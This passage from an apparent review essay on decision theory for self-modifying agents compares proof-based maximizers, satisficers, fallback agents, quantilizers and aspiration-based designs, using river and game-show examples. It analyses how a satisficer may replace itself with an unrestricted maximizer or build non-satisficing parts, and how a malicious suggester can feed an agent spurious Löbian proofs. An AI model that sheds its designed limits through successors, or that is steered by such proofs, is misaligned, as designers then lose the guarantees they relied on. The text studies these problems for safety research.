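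### Rivals that are agents themselves

The cart is an unusually simple alternative because the parent knows exactly what it is worth. But an action also determines which code the agent runs next, so every program the parent could install is another alternative. A memory of only 1,000 bits can hold any one of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different programs, a number with 302 digits. A maximizer must prove that its chosen program does at least as well as each of the others.

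A proof can bound a huge set of alternatives at once, so the agent doesn't have to examine each one. Route-planning software does this when it proves that no tour of fifty towns is shorter than the one it has found. The river agent can likewise reason that no program it might install will get more than 0.92 from a handover with these risks, because no program can do better than the maximum.

But this upper bound comes from facts about the river and the chance of a breakdown. As with the Gödel machine's searcher, trusting a rival agent's reasoning can raise the minimum value that the parent is sure of, but it doesn't lower the upper bound. A guaranteed minimum is enough for a satisficer or a fallback agent, because it only needs to know that the successor is worth at least a certain amount. A maximizer also needs an upper limit on the value of the agents it doesn't build, and it is hard to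 put a limit on what a capable reasoner might think of.

The parent may therefore be unable to approve either of two candidate successors. If it can prove only that each is worth between 0.53 and 0.92, it can't show that either is at least as good as the other. A fallback agent could build either one.

The parent can sometimes compare two successors directly, without needing bounds. For example, a successor that wastes an hour and some fuel and then does exactly what another would do is no better than the other. This works for similar programs, but not for programs that search in different ways, unless the parent can prove that one will find everything useful that the other would.

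### The form of the claim makes no difference

One possible explanation is that "best" is too complicated a claim for the parent to trust a successor's proof of it. Fallenstein's endless sequence of theories supports trust only in claims that some checkable fact holds for all numbers, and Fallenstein and Soares had to use discounting to put "at least as good as the fallback" into this form.

"At least as good as every available action" can take the same form. For each *x* in A, with *x* in place of the fallback action, the discounted comparison says that a certain finite calculation comes out right for all *N* and *M*. The whole criterion then says:

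> For all *N* and *M*, and every *x* in A: the calculation that compares *a* with *x* comes out right.

A single failed calculation would still refute this claim. Fallenstein's theories therefore support trust in a successor's proofs of optimality as well as they support trust in its proofs that it has matched a fallback, under the same assumptions about computable utilities and weights. The difficulty for a maximizer is that its parent must also prove things about the success of the search and the value of the rivals.

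Fallenstein and Soares assume that the agent has finitely many actions. A maximizer depends on this assumption more than other agents do, because an infinite set of actions may have no best one. Suppose an agent can wait any positive number of days *n*, and waiting *n* days yields a utility of 1 − 1/*n*. Every wait is worse than a longer one, so none can be proved optimal. An agent that accepts any utility of at least 0.9 can wait ten days.

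### Cases in which a maximizer can succeed

A maximizer can approve a successor if it can prove that building the successor reaches the ceiling, the highest value that any action could have. In the register game, a successor that tries every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 8 is certain to find a solution. If the parent can also prove that the successor will write the solution into the registers, it can prove that building the successor is worth $20. The parent then doesn't need any information about its other options, because none can pay more.

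This argument works only if building the successor carries no risk. If there is one chance in a million that the successor breaks down and leaves the registers untouched, building it is worth $19.99998. The parent then has to prove that no other action is worth more, including building a slightly sturdier successor.

A successor that provably searches a short list can also pass without reaching the ceiling. Suppose the cart waits, so that the successor can use it after reading the gauge. Let it be worth 0.5 in low water and 0.8 in high water. Since low water is twice as likely as high, sending the cart at once is still worth 0.60. The successor's list contains only the ferry and the cart, and its program works out the value of each and takes the better one:

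| What happens after the handover | Probability | Ferry | Cart | What the successor gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low water | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| High water | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Breakdown | 0.1 | | | 0.2 |
| Weighted average | | | | 0.62 |

The parent can now prove that the handover is worth 0.62, which is more than the cart's 0.60, the porter's 0.50 or doing nothing. If these are its only other options, it has proved that the handover is best. The handover is worth more because the benefit of choosing after the gauge has been read outweighs the risk of a breakdown here.

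But this successor can't find the boatman, because he isn't on its list. A more useful successor would work out the better of the ferry and the cart, keep it in reserve, and then look for something better. The parent could approve that successor too, since it would be worth at least 0.62. But that successor is a fallback agent. So a proof-based maximizer may be able to approve a successor with a more tolerant criterion but have to reject one with its own, in which case the maximizer's design doesn't tile.

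### A maximizer with something to do by default

A designer who saw the medicine left on the bank would probably give the agent a sensible way to act when it has no proof. The Gödel machine's problem solver already serves this purpose, and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that it can follow an ordinary utility-maximizing policy, which chooses actions by calculation rather than proof.

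If the maximizer sends the porter by default whenever it can't prove that any action is best, it has the fallback agent's guarantee that it will never do worse than sending the porter. This is because any action it proves best is at least as good as every alternative, including sending him.

A default also limits the loss from a failed search, which is why the parent could count on 0.53 from a successor with the ferry in reserve and only 0.02 from one without it. But a default doesn't help the maximizer prove that an action beats all its rivals. With the cart at 0.60, the maximizer still can't prove that anything is best, so it sends the porter for 0.50. It could have proved that the cart and the handover were both better than the porter, but its criterion doesn't allow it to act on those proofs.

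### The status of the negative claim

Because of the special cases, it is too strong to say that a proof-based maximizer can never approve a successor. But the general argument by which other agents approve their successors doesn't apply to maximizers, and neither the 2013 paper nor the 2014 paper contains a general argument to replace it.

Near the end of their paper, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff say only that they did not see how to make the proof work for agents that must find the best action, and that they doubt this is the right problem to solve. Fallenstein and Soares say only that their proof fails for Gödel machines, which have to beat one particular alternative. A general impossibility theorem would have to specify which environments and sets of actions it covered, because a maximizer succeeds easily in some cases.

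Yudkowsky put it more strongly in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, giving "maximization is impossible" as one reason the paper has no good method for agents with limited computing power. He seems to mean that such an agent can't survey everything it might do. Later in the discussion, he lists designing a criterion for limited agents among the problems the paper doesn't even partly solve. Another participant mentions an impossibility proof that covers a broad class of agents, but that proof is about the Löbian obstacle, which also affects satisficers.

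Little work since then directly addresses the question. According to the introduction to *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, the known results for agents that use proofs are about achieving a goal, either directly or through a finite chain of successors. Demski and colleagues study maximizers, but these agents don't have to prove that their actions are best.

The weaker claim therefore rests partly on an argument and partly on a report that two pairs of researchers tried the obvious proof without success. The argument is more convincing because it shows which extra facts the parent needs, and the river example shows that an agent can know a good deal about its situation and still lack them.

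### Proofs about actions not taken

Agents that choose by proof can also go wrong when no successor is involved. A maximizer has to prove things about the actions it will not take, and if it states these as "if I take this action, then …", some valid proofs will mislead it.

The standard example is the five-and-ten problem. An agent that cares only about how much money it gets can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It knows its own program and the rules of the game, and it looks for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the $5, I get *x* dollars, and if I take the $10, I get *y* dollars". If it finds one in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains why this agent always takes the $5 if it has enough time to search.

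Let φ be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0". The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose φ has a proof. The agent will find it and, because 5 is more than 0, will take the $5.
2. The first half of φ is then true, since the agent gets $5. The second half is true as well, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and a conditional with a false "if" part is true.
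3. So if φ has a proof, φ is true. The agent's theory can carry out this reasoning, so it proves □φ → φ.
4. By Löb's theorem, the theory proves φ. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

All of this is consistent, and φ is true. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof *spurious*. The proof makes the $10 look worthless only because the agent won't take it, and the agent won't take it because of the proof. More thought doesn't help, because the agent has made no logical mistake to discover.

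A satisficer that uses the same kind of conditional avoids this problem. Suppose it needs a proof that "if I take this bill, I get at least $10". If it had such a proof about the $5 bill, it would take that bill and get only $5, which would make the sentence false. A sound theory therefore has no such proof. The satisficer relies only on conditionals about the action it then takes, so none of them can be true merely because its "if" part is false.

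This also lets a hostile suggester do more than withhold a proof, which was the worst it could do with the registers. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes an agent that checks a proof supplied from outside. The agent takes an action if the proof shows that the action yields some amount and that any other choice yields no more. One action is worth 5 and the alternative is worth 10. A malicious program searches for a proof that the first action yields 5 and that anything else yields at most 5. Löb's theorem guarantees that such a proof exists, so the agent correctly accepts it and gets 5. The paper credits Fallenstein with first noticing this problem for updateless decision theory.

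The same thing can happen without malice. If the better action sets off a long and complicated computation before it yields its reward, a proof that works out its value has to follow that computation, so the proof is long too. The spurious proof can skip the computation because it doesn't have to establish what the better action really does. A searcher that starts with the shortest proofs may therefore find the spurious one first. If the complicated branch happened to yield 0 instead of 10, the agent would make the right choice for the wrong reason, and an observer would not notice the error.

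The criteria vulnerable to spurious proofs differ from those that have trouble approving successors. The agent in the five-and-ten problem has a default, the $10, and departs from it only on a proof that the alternative is better, yet it ends up worse off than if it had followed the default. So an agent with a fallback is exposed to spurious proofs whenever it expresses the fallback's value as a conditional about what happens if it follows the fallback. Fallenstein and Soares's agent avoids them as long as its function EU is correct for actions that it never takes. The maximizer in the river example was stuck even though it had correct values for everything it knew about.

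Researchers have proposed several ways to prevent spurious proofs. One relies on the agent never being quite certain what it will do, since its hardware could fail. Demski and Garrabrant give a counterexample, an agent that almost always goes left and could go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It keeps going left because it expects a damaged version of itself to do badly in many other ways, which makes going right look terrible. Another proposal is to make the agent try each action at random now and then, which gives it real evidence if it can't predict when it will do so. But an action may have different results when it comes as a surprise. An applicant for a job as a security guard might get away with a single random theft that an interviewer could not foresee, but would not get the job if stealing were a settled policy.

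In the comments on *Decision Theory* (2018), by abramdemski and Garrabrant, one reader suggests giving every action an infinitesimal probability, so that an agent is never certain it won't take a given action. Garrabrant replies with an example in which two agents run the same program, each faces the five-and-ten problem, and both get nothing if they choose differently. The reader's rule stops an agent from relying on a proof that it will take the $5 itself, but not from proving that its twin will. If the twin takes the $5, taking the $10 earns nothing. The agent can also prove that the two will choose the same amount, which favors the $10. Garrabrant supposes that the agent takes the $5 when its proofs conflict like this, which is enough to make the conclusion about the twin true.

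Garrabrant thinks a better place to start is the *chicken rule*, under which an agent that proves it will take some action takes a different one. If its theory is sound, the agent can never prove which bill it will take, because it would then take the other bill and make the proved statement false. With enough time, it proves that the $5 bill is worth $5 and the $10 bill is worth $10. But the rule was designed for agents that draw every consequence of what they have proved. An agent with a less orderly proof search might prove "I take the $5 and 1 + 1 = 2" without ever proving "I take the $5". It would then avoid triggering the rule and might still use what it proved to complete the same circular argument.

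## Whether this is a reason to build satisficers

Someone designing an agent that will build successors might take these results as a reason to build a satisficer. Within the limits on trust, satisficers can approve successors like themselves, and they need a proof about only one action, while a maximizer needs a proof about all of them. Arbital's *Other-izing* makes a similar point about agents that don't use proofs. An agent with limited computing power can't calculate the expected utility of every available action, so always choosing the best one isn't a realistic rule.

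Another reason to build satisficers, separate from the question of successors, is that people rarely manage to write down everything they care about, and an agent that pursues an incomplete objective as far as it can may destroy what the objective leaves out. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable AI with a fixed objective brings about a catastrophe. Under the same conditions, simple or random behavior is safe, and limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount both avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. A satisficer seems to limit itself because it can stop once it has enough, but it is also free to do other things, including building agents that don't stop.

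### What a bar lets through

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff pointed out in their 2013 paper that a satisficer is indifferent among all the actions that reach its level. Suppose the level is 2 × 10¹⁵, and the agent knows a plan worth 10¹⁶. It may carry out the plan. It may also hold a lottery with a 30 per cent chance of carrying out the plan, a 60 per cent chance of achieving nothing and a 10 per cent chance of a loss of 10¹⁶:

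> 0.3 × 10¹⁶ + 0.6 × 0 + 0.1 × (−10¹⁶) = 2 × 10¹⁵

The lottery exactly reaches the required level, so the agent can prove it acceptable. The argument that lets satisficers approve each other doesn't exclude it either, because a parent requires only that its successor's actions reach that level.

Raising the level helps only partly. With a level of 9 × 10¹⁵, the agent may still accept a 5 per cent chance of losing 10¹⁶ if it carries out the plan the other 95 per cent of the time. Only a level of 10¹⁶ would exclude every such lottery, and the designer would have to know that 10¹⁶ is the most the agent can achieve to choose it. If the designer guesses too high, the agent does nothing. Arbital gives a milder case, in which the level is 0.95 and the agent has a policy worth 0.98. The agent may then follow a policy worth 0 about 3 per cent of the time and still meet the level.

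In practice a satisficer might never hold such a lottery. If it takes the first acceptable action it finds, it will probably find the plan before the plan combined with a roll of the dice. But then its good behavior comes from the order of its search, not from its criterion. For this reason, a reader of Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) complains that a satisficer isn't well defined until someone specifies how it chooses among acceptable actions.

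Another reader suggests moving the limit into the utility function. Suppose an agent wants nine paperclips. If it accepts any action with an *expected* number of at least nine, it may take a gamble with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, since the expected number is ten. If its utility instead rises with each paperclip up to nine and then stays flat, the gamble is almost worthless and the agent makes nine.

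But this agent maximizes a capped utility function, and the cap doesn't make it stop optimizing. *Mild optimization*, a reference page on designs that avoid extreme effort, describes an AI whose utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. The AI prefers a 0.9999 chance of a pink car to a 0.999 chance, so it may keep painting cars indefinitely to make that outcome slightly more likely. If a capped maximizer acts only on proof, it also has the ordinary maximizer's difficulty in approving successors.

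### Approving one's own kind and remaining that kind

A design is *reflectively consistent* if its agents can approve successors of the same design, and *reflectively stable* if they approve only such successors. Yudkowsky's usual example of stability is an agent that maximizes paperclips. Under ordinary circumstances it approves only changes to its code that preserve this goal, because an agent with any other goal would make fewer paperclips. A causal decision theorist, which considers only what its own action will cause, isn't reflectively consistent, because it will rewrite itself into a different design if it expects others to predict its choices and reward or punish it accordingly.

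A satisficer is usually consistent but not stable, because it judges the results of building a successor, not the successor's design. If its threshold is θ and it expects a maximizer to achieve at least θ, building the maximizer is acceptable.

The river agent, a reconstructed example, shows how this works with proofs. Suppose the agent is a satisficer with a level of 0.50. It could hand over to a maximizer that reads the gauge and sends the ferry unless it proves that another action is best. Any action the maximizer proves best is at least as good as the ferry. So if the agent trusts the maximizer's theory, it can count on the same 0.53 as before, which is above its level, and it may hand over.

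A proof-based maximizer may be unable to approve another maximizer, while a satisficer can approve one easily. This weakens the safety case for satisficers, because what a designer has shown about a satisficer no longer applies once it replaces itself with a maximizer. Arbital adds that even a satisficer that never completely rewrites itself could build parts that don't satisfice, inside itself or in its surroundings.

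A designer could try to forbid this by requiring proof that no successor is a maximizer, but would then have to define "maximizer" for every piece of machinery the agent might build. *Mild optimization* notes that even a thermostat forces part of the world toward a particular state. An agent's own thinking also includes many steps where taking the highest-ranking solution is as easy as taking a random good one.

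### When a satisficer has to change

Armstrong makes the stronger claim that satisficers don't merely tolerate becoming maximizers but tend toward it. The argument starts from an inequality between expected utilities:

> E(U, given an agent that maximizes U) ≥ E(U, given an agent that satisfices U)

A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, but a satisficer sometimes doesn't. If a satisficer's goal is complicated to reach directly and rewriting itself is simple, becoming a maximizer is the easier way to reach its target level of expected utility. Armstrong concludes that, unless other agents punish maximizers, people should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers.

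The inequality depends on the maximizer finding the best decision, which a proof-based maximizer often can't do. When the cart was worth 0.60, the maximizer left the medicine on the bank, but a satisficer with a level of 0.50 would have sent the cart. Armstrong's argument therefore gives a satisficer no reason to become a maximizer that requires proof and has no sensible default. The argument applies better to maximizers that estimate.

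An agent that already has enough expected utility also has no reason to seek more, as several readers of *Satisficers want to become maximisers* objected. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximizer would itself be good enough, while remaining a satisficer might not be. A reader called BruceyB gave an example of this.

Sally is a satisficer with a level of 9 paperclips, and she is about to appear on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses those, she gets 10. Sally knows that after winning she will accept the 9, because they meet her bar. Before the toss, her prospects are:

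| Sally's design after the toss | If she loses | If she wins | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficer with a level of 9 | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| Maximizer | 8 | 10 | 9 |

Sally reaches 9 if she becomes a maximizer, but not if she stays as she is. So she can't approve a copy of herself, and in this game her design isn't even reflectively consistent.

This is consistent with the proof that satisficers can approve their own kind. That proof relies on the assumption that every outcome the successor might produce either reaches the level or counts as the null outcome, and 8 paperclips do neither. A risk of breakdown creates the same problem for a river agent with a fixed level.

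However, Sally could also install a satisficer with a level of 10. It would refuse the first offer, accept the second and give her the same expected 9 paperclips. She needs a successor with a higher standard than her own, and a maximizer is one kind that qualifies.

Sally wouldn't need to rewrite herself if she chose a complete strategy in advance and kept to it, as an agent using updateless decision theory does. With a level of 9, she would follow "refuse the first offer", because no other strategy reaches that level. Armstrong took this to mean that an updateless satisficer already behaves like a maximizer in many situations. A reader replied that it remains closer to a satisficer, because it can still choose freely whenever several strategies reach the level. With a level of 8.5, for example, Sally could take either offer.

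Another reader argued that the whole problem comes from a badly specified utility function. If Sally's utility stopped rising at 9 paperclips, a win would be worth 9 to her whichever offer she took, and she would have no reason to change. Armstrong answered that she would then be a maximizer with a bounded utility function, and the two agreed that they were mostly arguing about words. The distinction still matters for successors, because a Sally who accepts any action with high enough expected utility may replace herself with a maximizer, while capping her utility makes her one from the start.

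One might instead require the satisficer to keep its expected utility above the threshold. Armstrong tried this and found that the agent would blind itself or switch itself off after reaching the threshold, because its expected utility could never fall if it learned nothing more.

### A ceiling as well as a floor

Armstrong later proposed a *doubly bounded satisficer*, which keeps its expected utility between a lower and an upper bound. It will generally not become a maximizer of the same utility function, because the maximizer would probably exceed the upper bound.

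Suppose the river agent's bounds are 0.50 and 0.60. A successor that finds the boatman in low water makes the handover worth 0.71, so a sound theory can't prove that it stays within the bounds. Apart from the risk of a breakdown, the parent can approve a successor with the same two bounds, because if each of its actions is worth between 0.50 and 0.60, so is their average. The proof for ordinary satisficers therefore extends to this design (again a reconstruction), but the upper bound excludes some successors that an ordinary satisficer would accept.

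The design has odd effects, though. Suppose sending the ferry is worth either 1 or 0.1, with equal probability, and the agent could read a report that reveals which. Without reading it, the agent values sending the ferry at 0.55, which is acceptable. After reading it, the agent would know the actual value, and neither 1 nor 0.1 is acceptable. If the agent can't rewrite itself, it may prefer not to read the report.

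The upper bound doesn't exclude every maximizer either. The agent may build one whose best result happens to fall within the bounds. It may also turn itself into a maximizer of a different function that equals 1 if the original utility stays within the bounds and 0 otherwise. That successor could go to great lengths to become slightly more certain that the original utility stays within the bounds, like the AI that keeps painting cars.

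### Whether a fallback helps

An agent with a fallback isn't reflectively stable either. It can approve any successor that does at least as well as the fallback, including a maximizer that follows the fallback whenever it has no proof. Arbital draws the same conclusion about meliorizers, since becoming a maximizer may have a higher expected utility than remaining a meliorizer.

But a fallback does avoid Sally's predicament. Suppose her fallback is to accept whatever the host offers first, which is worth 8.5 before the toss. If she remains a fallback agent, she will do at least that well, so she can approve a copy of herself. She may become a maximizer, but she doesn't have to, because the fallback's value already includes the risk of losing the toss.

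A good fallback also leads the agent to reject the lottery. If the agent's fallback is the plan worth 10¹⁶, it rejects a lottery worth 2 × 10¹⁵. If its fallback is to do nothing, which is worth 0, it may accept that lottery and many worse ones.

### A theorem in favor of maximizers

*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* argues that, under certain assumptions, there is no stable alternative to maximizing. In the paper, an agent faces a *scenario*, which is an ordered list of actions, each paired with a lottery (a probability distribution over a finite set of outcomes). The agent is a *consequentialist* if this list alone determines which action it takes, or the probability that it takes each one. An agent that always takes the first action on the list is therefore a consequentialist.

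The other assumption is about a leader choosing a successor. The successor will face one of several scenarios, drawn with known probabilities that don't depend on who the successor is. Each candidate therefore gives an overall lottery over outcomes, and the leader chooses from a list of these lotteries. The leader is reflectively stable if, whenever some candidate would produce the same outcomes as the leader in every scenario, the leader chooses the lottery that such a candidate gives.

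The theorem states that a consequentialist is reflectively stable in this sense, for any number of scenarios, exactly when it maximizes expected utility.

Other designs fail because the leader sees only the lotteries, so it can't tell whether a successor shares its design. Suppose the leader is a satisficer that takes the first action on its list worth at least 0.50, and every scenario its successor might face offers two actions, worth 0.60 and 0.90 in that order. A copy of the leader would take the 0.60 action, and a maximizer would take the 0.90 action. Both successors meet the leader's threshold, so it picks whichever comes first on its list.

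The general proof uses the same lack of information. Suppose an agent could have shifted the probabilities of its outcomes one way in one scenario and the opposite way in another, but did neither. One can then construct two choices between successors that look identical to the agent, even though the successor that behaves like it is listed first in one and second in the other. No consequentialist can choose correctly in both cases. A stable agent's rejected shifts must therefore all lie on one side of a plane through its own choice, or on the plane itself. The direction perpendicular to that plane gives each outcome a utility, and the agent always goes as far as it can in that direction. Further directions settle any ties, so no indifference remains.

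The conclusion resembles that of Peter Hammond's *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988), which starts from decision trees with branches for choices and chance events.

None of this contradicts the finding about proofs. The theorem is about agents that must choose their own kind whenever they can, a test satisficers were already known to fail, while the finding about proofs is that satisficers *may* choose their own kind. The theorem also assumes that the leader knows the lottery each successor would produce, which a parent following the Vingean principle doesn't know. With that knowledge, a maximizer can choose its own kind. A successor that gets the best result in every scenario also gets the best average, so the leader can see that no candidate is better. The proof-based maximizer by the river was stuck because it lacked that knowledge.

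A satisficer that prefers successors of its own design whenever they reach the bar would choose the copy in either position. The theorem doesn't apply to it, because it considers something besides the lotteries and so isn't a consequentialist in the required sense. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out stable alternatives to maximizing, but it shows that they must consider more than the outcomes of their present options.

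### Choosing at random from the best

Yudkowsky calls the search for such an alternative the *other-izer problem*. Arbital describes the task as finding a criterion other than maximizing, satisficing or meliorizing that an agent with limited computing power could use, and that is at least reflectively consistent and preferably stable. A solution to *mild optimization* would ideally also include an adjustable setting that controls how hard the agent tries and that its successors would keep.

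Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* is the best-known candidate. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from a top fraction, in proportion to the base distribution. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10 per cent.

Suppose a human dispatcher is equally likely to propose any of 1,000 plans for delivering the medicine. One plan is to seize every boat on the river, and it ranks first because the utility function counts only medicine. A maximizer is certain to choose it. The dispatcher would propose it with probability 1 in 1,000, and a 0.1-quantilizer chooses it with probability 1 in 100. The quantilizer makes no plan more than ten times as likely as the dispatcher does, so the expected harm from its side effects is at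 most ten times the dispatcher's. For a 0.01-quantilizer, the factor is 100. Taylor proved that no strategy that guarantees the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected utility.

The same limit applies to building a maximizer. MIRI says that maximizing may be a good way to satisfice but isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize. If people hardly ever delegate to maximizers, a quantilizer based on their behavior will hardly ever do so either.

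How much protection this gives depends on the base distribution. Suppose five of the 1,000 plans involve building a maximizer, and all five rank among the top ten. A 0.1-quantilizer then has a 5 per cent chance of building a maximizer, and a 0.01-quantilizer has a 50 per cent chance. A participant in the discussion of *infrafunctions and robust optimization* expects something similar in practice, because simple distributions over policies don't clearly separate the policies that create optimizers from the rest.

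The protection also weakens with repetition. Over ten choices, a 0.1-quantilizer could make a particular sequence of actions up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as the base distribution does, and Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. This seriously limits the protection for a line of successors that each make their own choices. A quantilizer that had to prove an action belonged in the top tenth would also again need facts about most of the alternatives, though a program could estimate the ranking from a sample.

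### A quantilizer that would keep its dice

Randomizing also makes stability harder to achieve. Under an ordinary utility function, a random mixture of actions is optimal only if every action in it is optimal. A quantilizer that knows which of its top actions is best, and judges changes to itself by the same utility function, would therefore do better to stop randomizing.

*infrafunctions and robust optimization* proposes a way to remove this incentive. Its agent doesn't trust its utility function completely. It believes only that the function's error is small on average over the base distribution, and it judges every choice by the worst error that this belief allows. Suppose the average error over the 1,000 plans is at most 0.001, so that the errors add up to at most 1. All of the error might fall on a single plan:

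| Choice | Apparent utility | Largest expected error | Utility in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best plan | 0.90 | 1 | −0.10 |
| A random plan from the best 100 | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.84 |

For such an agent, randomizing is the best response to its own doubts, and quantilizing is the optimal way to randomize. The post also proves that if the agent updates its objective in a particular way as it learns, no other objective would be better by its original standard. This is compatible with the theorem in favor of maximizers, because the update takes into account what the agent would have done had events gone differently, not just its present options.

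The same participant who worried about base distributions doubts that this is the real source of stability. If the error is that small on average, a plan to build a harmful maximizer must be very unlikely under the base distribution, so an ordinary quantilizer would already be safe from it. The hard part is finding a base distribution for which the assumption holds, and the proof takes that as given.

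*Quantilizers and Generative Models* questions whether quantilizers are worth building. It treats a quantilizer as a way of sampling from a model that generates actions, and argues that the quantilizer is more dangerous than the model to the same extent that it is more powerful. Quantilizing also takes many samples, since keeping only plans in the top 1 per cent means discarding about 99 random draws for each one kept.

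### Aiming for a target instead of a minimum

Aspiration-based designs replace the minimum with a target. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) studies agents that try to keep the expected values of several measures within a chosen set, without combining the measures into one number. The agent uses separate safety and performance criteria to choose among the policies that succeed.

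SatisfIA, a research project that Jobst Heitzig announced in 2023, uses shopping for apples to illustrate a version with one measure. An agent can walk to a market, take a bus that gets there in time with probability 2/3, or stay at home. At the market, it can buy one or two packs of three apples. Suppose it aims for an expected total of exactly 5 apples. Taking the bus yields at most 2/3 × 6 = 4 expected apples, so the agent walks. It then buys two packs with probability 2/3 and one pack with probability 1/3, which gives 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 3 = 5.

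In longer tasks, the agent calculates at each step the highest and lowest totals it could still expect, and adjusts its target for the next step to fit within that range. If its model of the world is correct and its original target lies within the initial range, the expected total equals that target exactly.

Sally would fare better with this design. Before the toss, her expected total can be anything from 8.5 to 9, so a target of 9 is at the top of the range. If she wins, the range becomes 9 to 10 and her target rises to 10, so she refuses the first offer without having to become a maximizer.

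An agent with an exact target for expected value also has no reason to exceed it, but the target does little to limit how the agent achieves it. If told to restore the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level, the agent could randomize between causing an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The project therefore relies on the additional safety criteria to choose among policies that hit the target.

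The project also requires designers to fix the decision procedure in advance. It treats the agent as separate from its environment and leaves agents that are part of their environment to later research. The guarantee covers the agent's later steps, but the project has not yet extended it to cases where the agent rewrites its own code or builds another agent.

### The cost of trying less hard

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind did not expect the safety benefits of satisficers and quantilizers to justify their drawbacks, because they restrict an agent's planning everywhere, including where more effort would do no harm. Marklund and colleagues give a reason to accept some restriction, since their results imply that an AI with a fixed objective can avoid catastrophe only if something limits its capabilities. But satisficing may not limit capabilities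 for long, because the agent's successors may drop the restriction.

Other researchers keep the maximizer and change what it values. In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, a proponent of risk-averse AI says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. The proponent favors diminishing marginal utility, under which each additional unit of a good adds less than the one before. If utility is the square root of the amount, for example, a guaranteed 36 units are worth 6, while an even chance of 100 units or nothing is worth only 5. In December 2025, Roland Pihlakas proposed a research agenda for training AI with utility functions of this general shape. Such an agent has less to gain from extreme gambles, but it is still a maximizer, and its successors have to find the best action available.

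## Maximizers that estimate instead of proving

An ordinary maximizer takes the action with the highest *estimated* expected utility. It doesn't have to prove that its estimate is accurate or that every other action is worse, so it always has an action to take.

The river agent shows how much this changes. When the cart was worth 0.60, the proof-based maximizer left the medicine on the bank. An agent that estimates would judge how likely the successor is to find something as good as the boatman in low water, and would count on the ferry otherwise. If it puts the chance at one half, it values the handover at:

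> 0.6 × (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.62

So it hands over. If it puts the chance at 20 per cent, the handover comes to about 0.57 and it sends the cart. The two options are equal at a chance of about 39 per cent. The agent may misjudge the chance and choose badly, but it will still reach a decision.

An early reader of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper objected to its complaint that limited agents cannot maximize. Poker players can't see all the cards, the reader pointed out, but they still maximize their *expected* winnings. The reader argued that a planner who can't compute every route between fifty towns should likewise maximize expected utility under *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about facts that already follow from what one knows. For example, someone who has no time to calculate the trillionth digit of π can still reasonably assign a 10 per cent probability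 to its being a 7.

The objection deals well with two of the three things that a proof-based maximizer had to prove. The parent can estimate whether the successor's search will succeed and how the handover compares with the alternatives. But it still has to decide how far to trust the successor's conclusions, which are now estimates too.

### Löb's theorem with probabilities

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013, as Demski and colleagues recount, that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning.

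To see why, replace "φ is provable" with "φ has a probability of at least 0.9", where the probabilities belong to a system that can also reason about them. If Löb's theorem carried over, the system could prove "if φ has a probability of at least 0.9, then φ" only when it could prove φ itself. A contradiction such as 0 = 1 is a counterexample:

1. The system proves that 0 = 1 is false, and it knows that it gives a probability close to 1 to whatever it proves.
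2. It also knows that its probabilities for a sentence and for the sentence's negation add up to 1. It can therefore prove that its probability for 0 = 1 is below 0.9.
3. So it can prove "if 0 = 1 has a probability of at least 0.9, then 0 = 1", because the "if" part is provably false.
4. It does not prove that 0 = 1.

A consistent theory such as ZFC can't take the second step, because it can't prove its own consistency.

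The usual proof of Löb's theorem fails for a system that assigns probabilities. The proof relies on the fact that a theory that proves φ can also prove that it does so, and the probabilistic counterpart of this fact holds only with a margin. A system that gives φ a probability of 0.9 can be sure that this probability is above 0.899, or above 0.89999, but not that it is at least 0.9. The margin can be as small as one likes, but the proof works only if the margin is zero, which it can't be.

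Sentences that refer to their own probability make the margin necessary. The sentence "this sentence has a probability below 0.3" is false if its probability is 0.3 or more and true otherwise. A system that knew its own probabilities exactly could not consistently assign the sentence a probability. A system that knows them only approximately can give it a probability of about 0.3 and remain unsure whether the exact figure is below 0.3.

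Paul Christiano and colleagues showed that probabilities of this kind exist in principle, but this does not yet give an agent a way to approve successors. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, which announced the result, warns that the Löbian obstacle remains until someone specifies a version that a computer could use and works through the case of a self-modifying agent. After a later workshop, GreaterWrong's list of open problems still included whether Christiano's system overcomes the obstacle.

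A parent that estimates probabilities also needs a different form of trust, such as the rule "if I learned that my successor's estimate is *x*, my own estimate would be *x*". It should not treat φ as true whenever its successor gives φ a probability of 0.9, since about one in ten such statements should be false. Adopting the successor's estimate is reasonable when the successor knows everything the parent knows and reasons at least as well. It fails when someone has selected which estimates the parent sees, as with the bet on a fair coin that the suggester offered only after tails.

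### Agents that don't want to change

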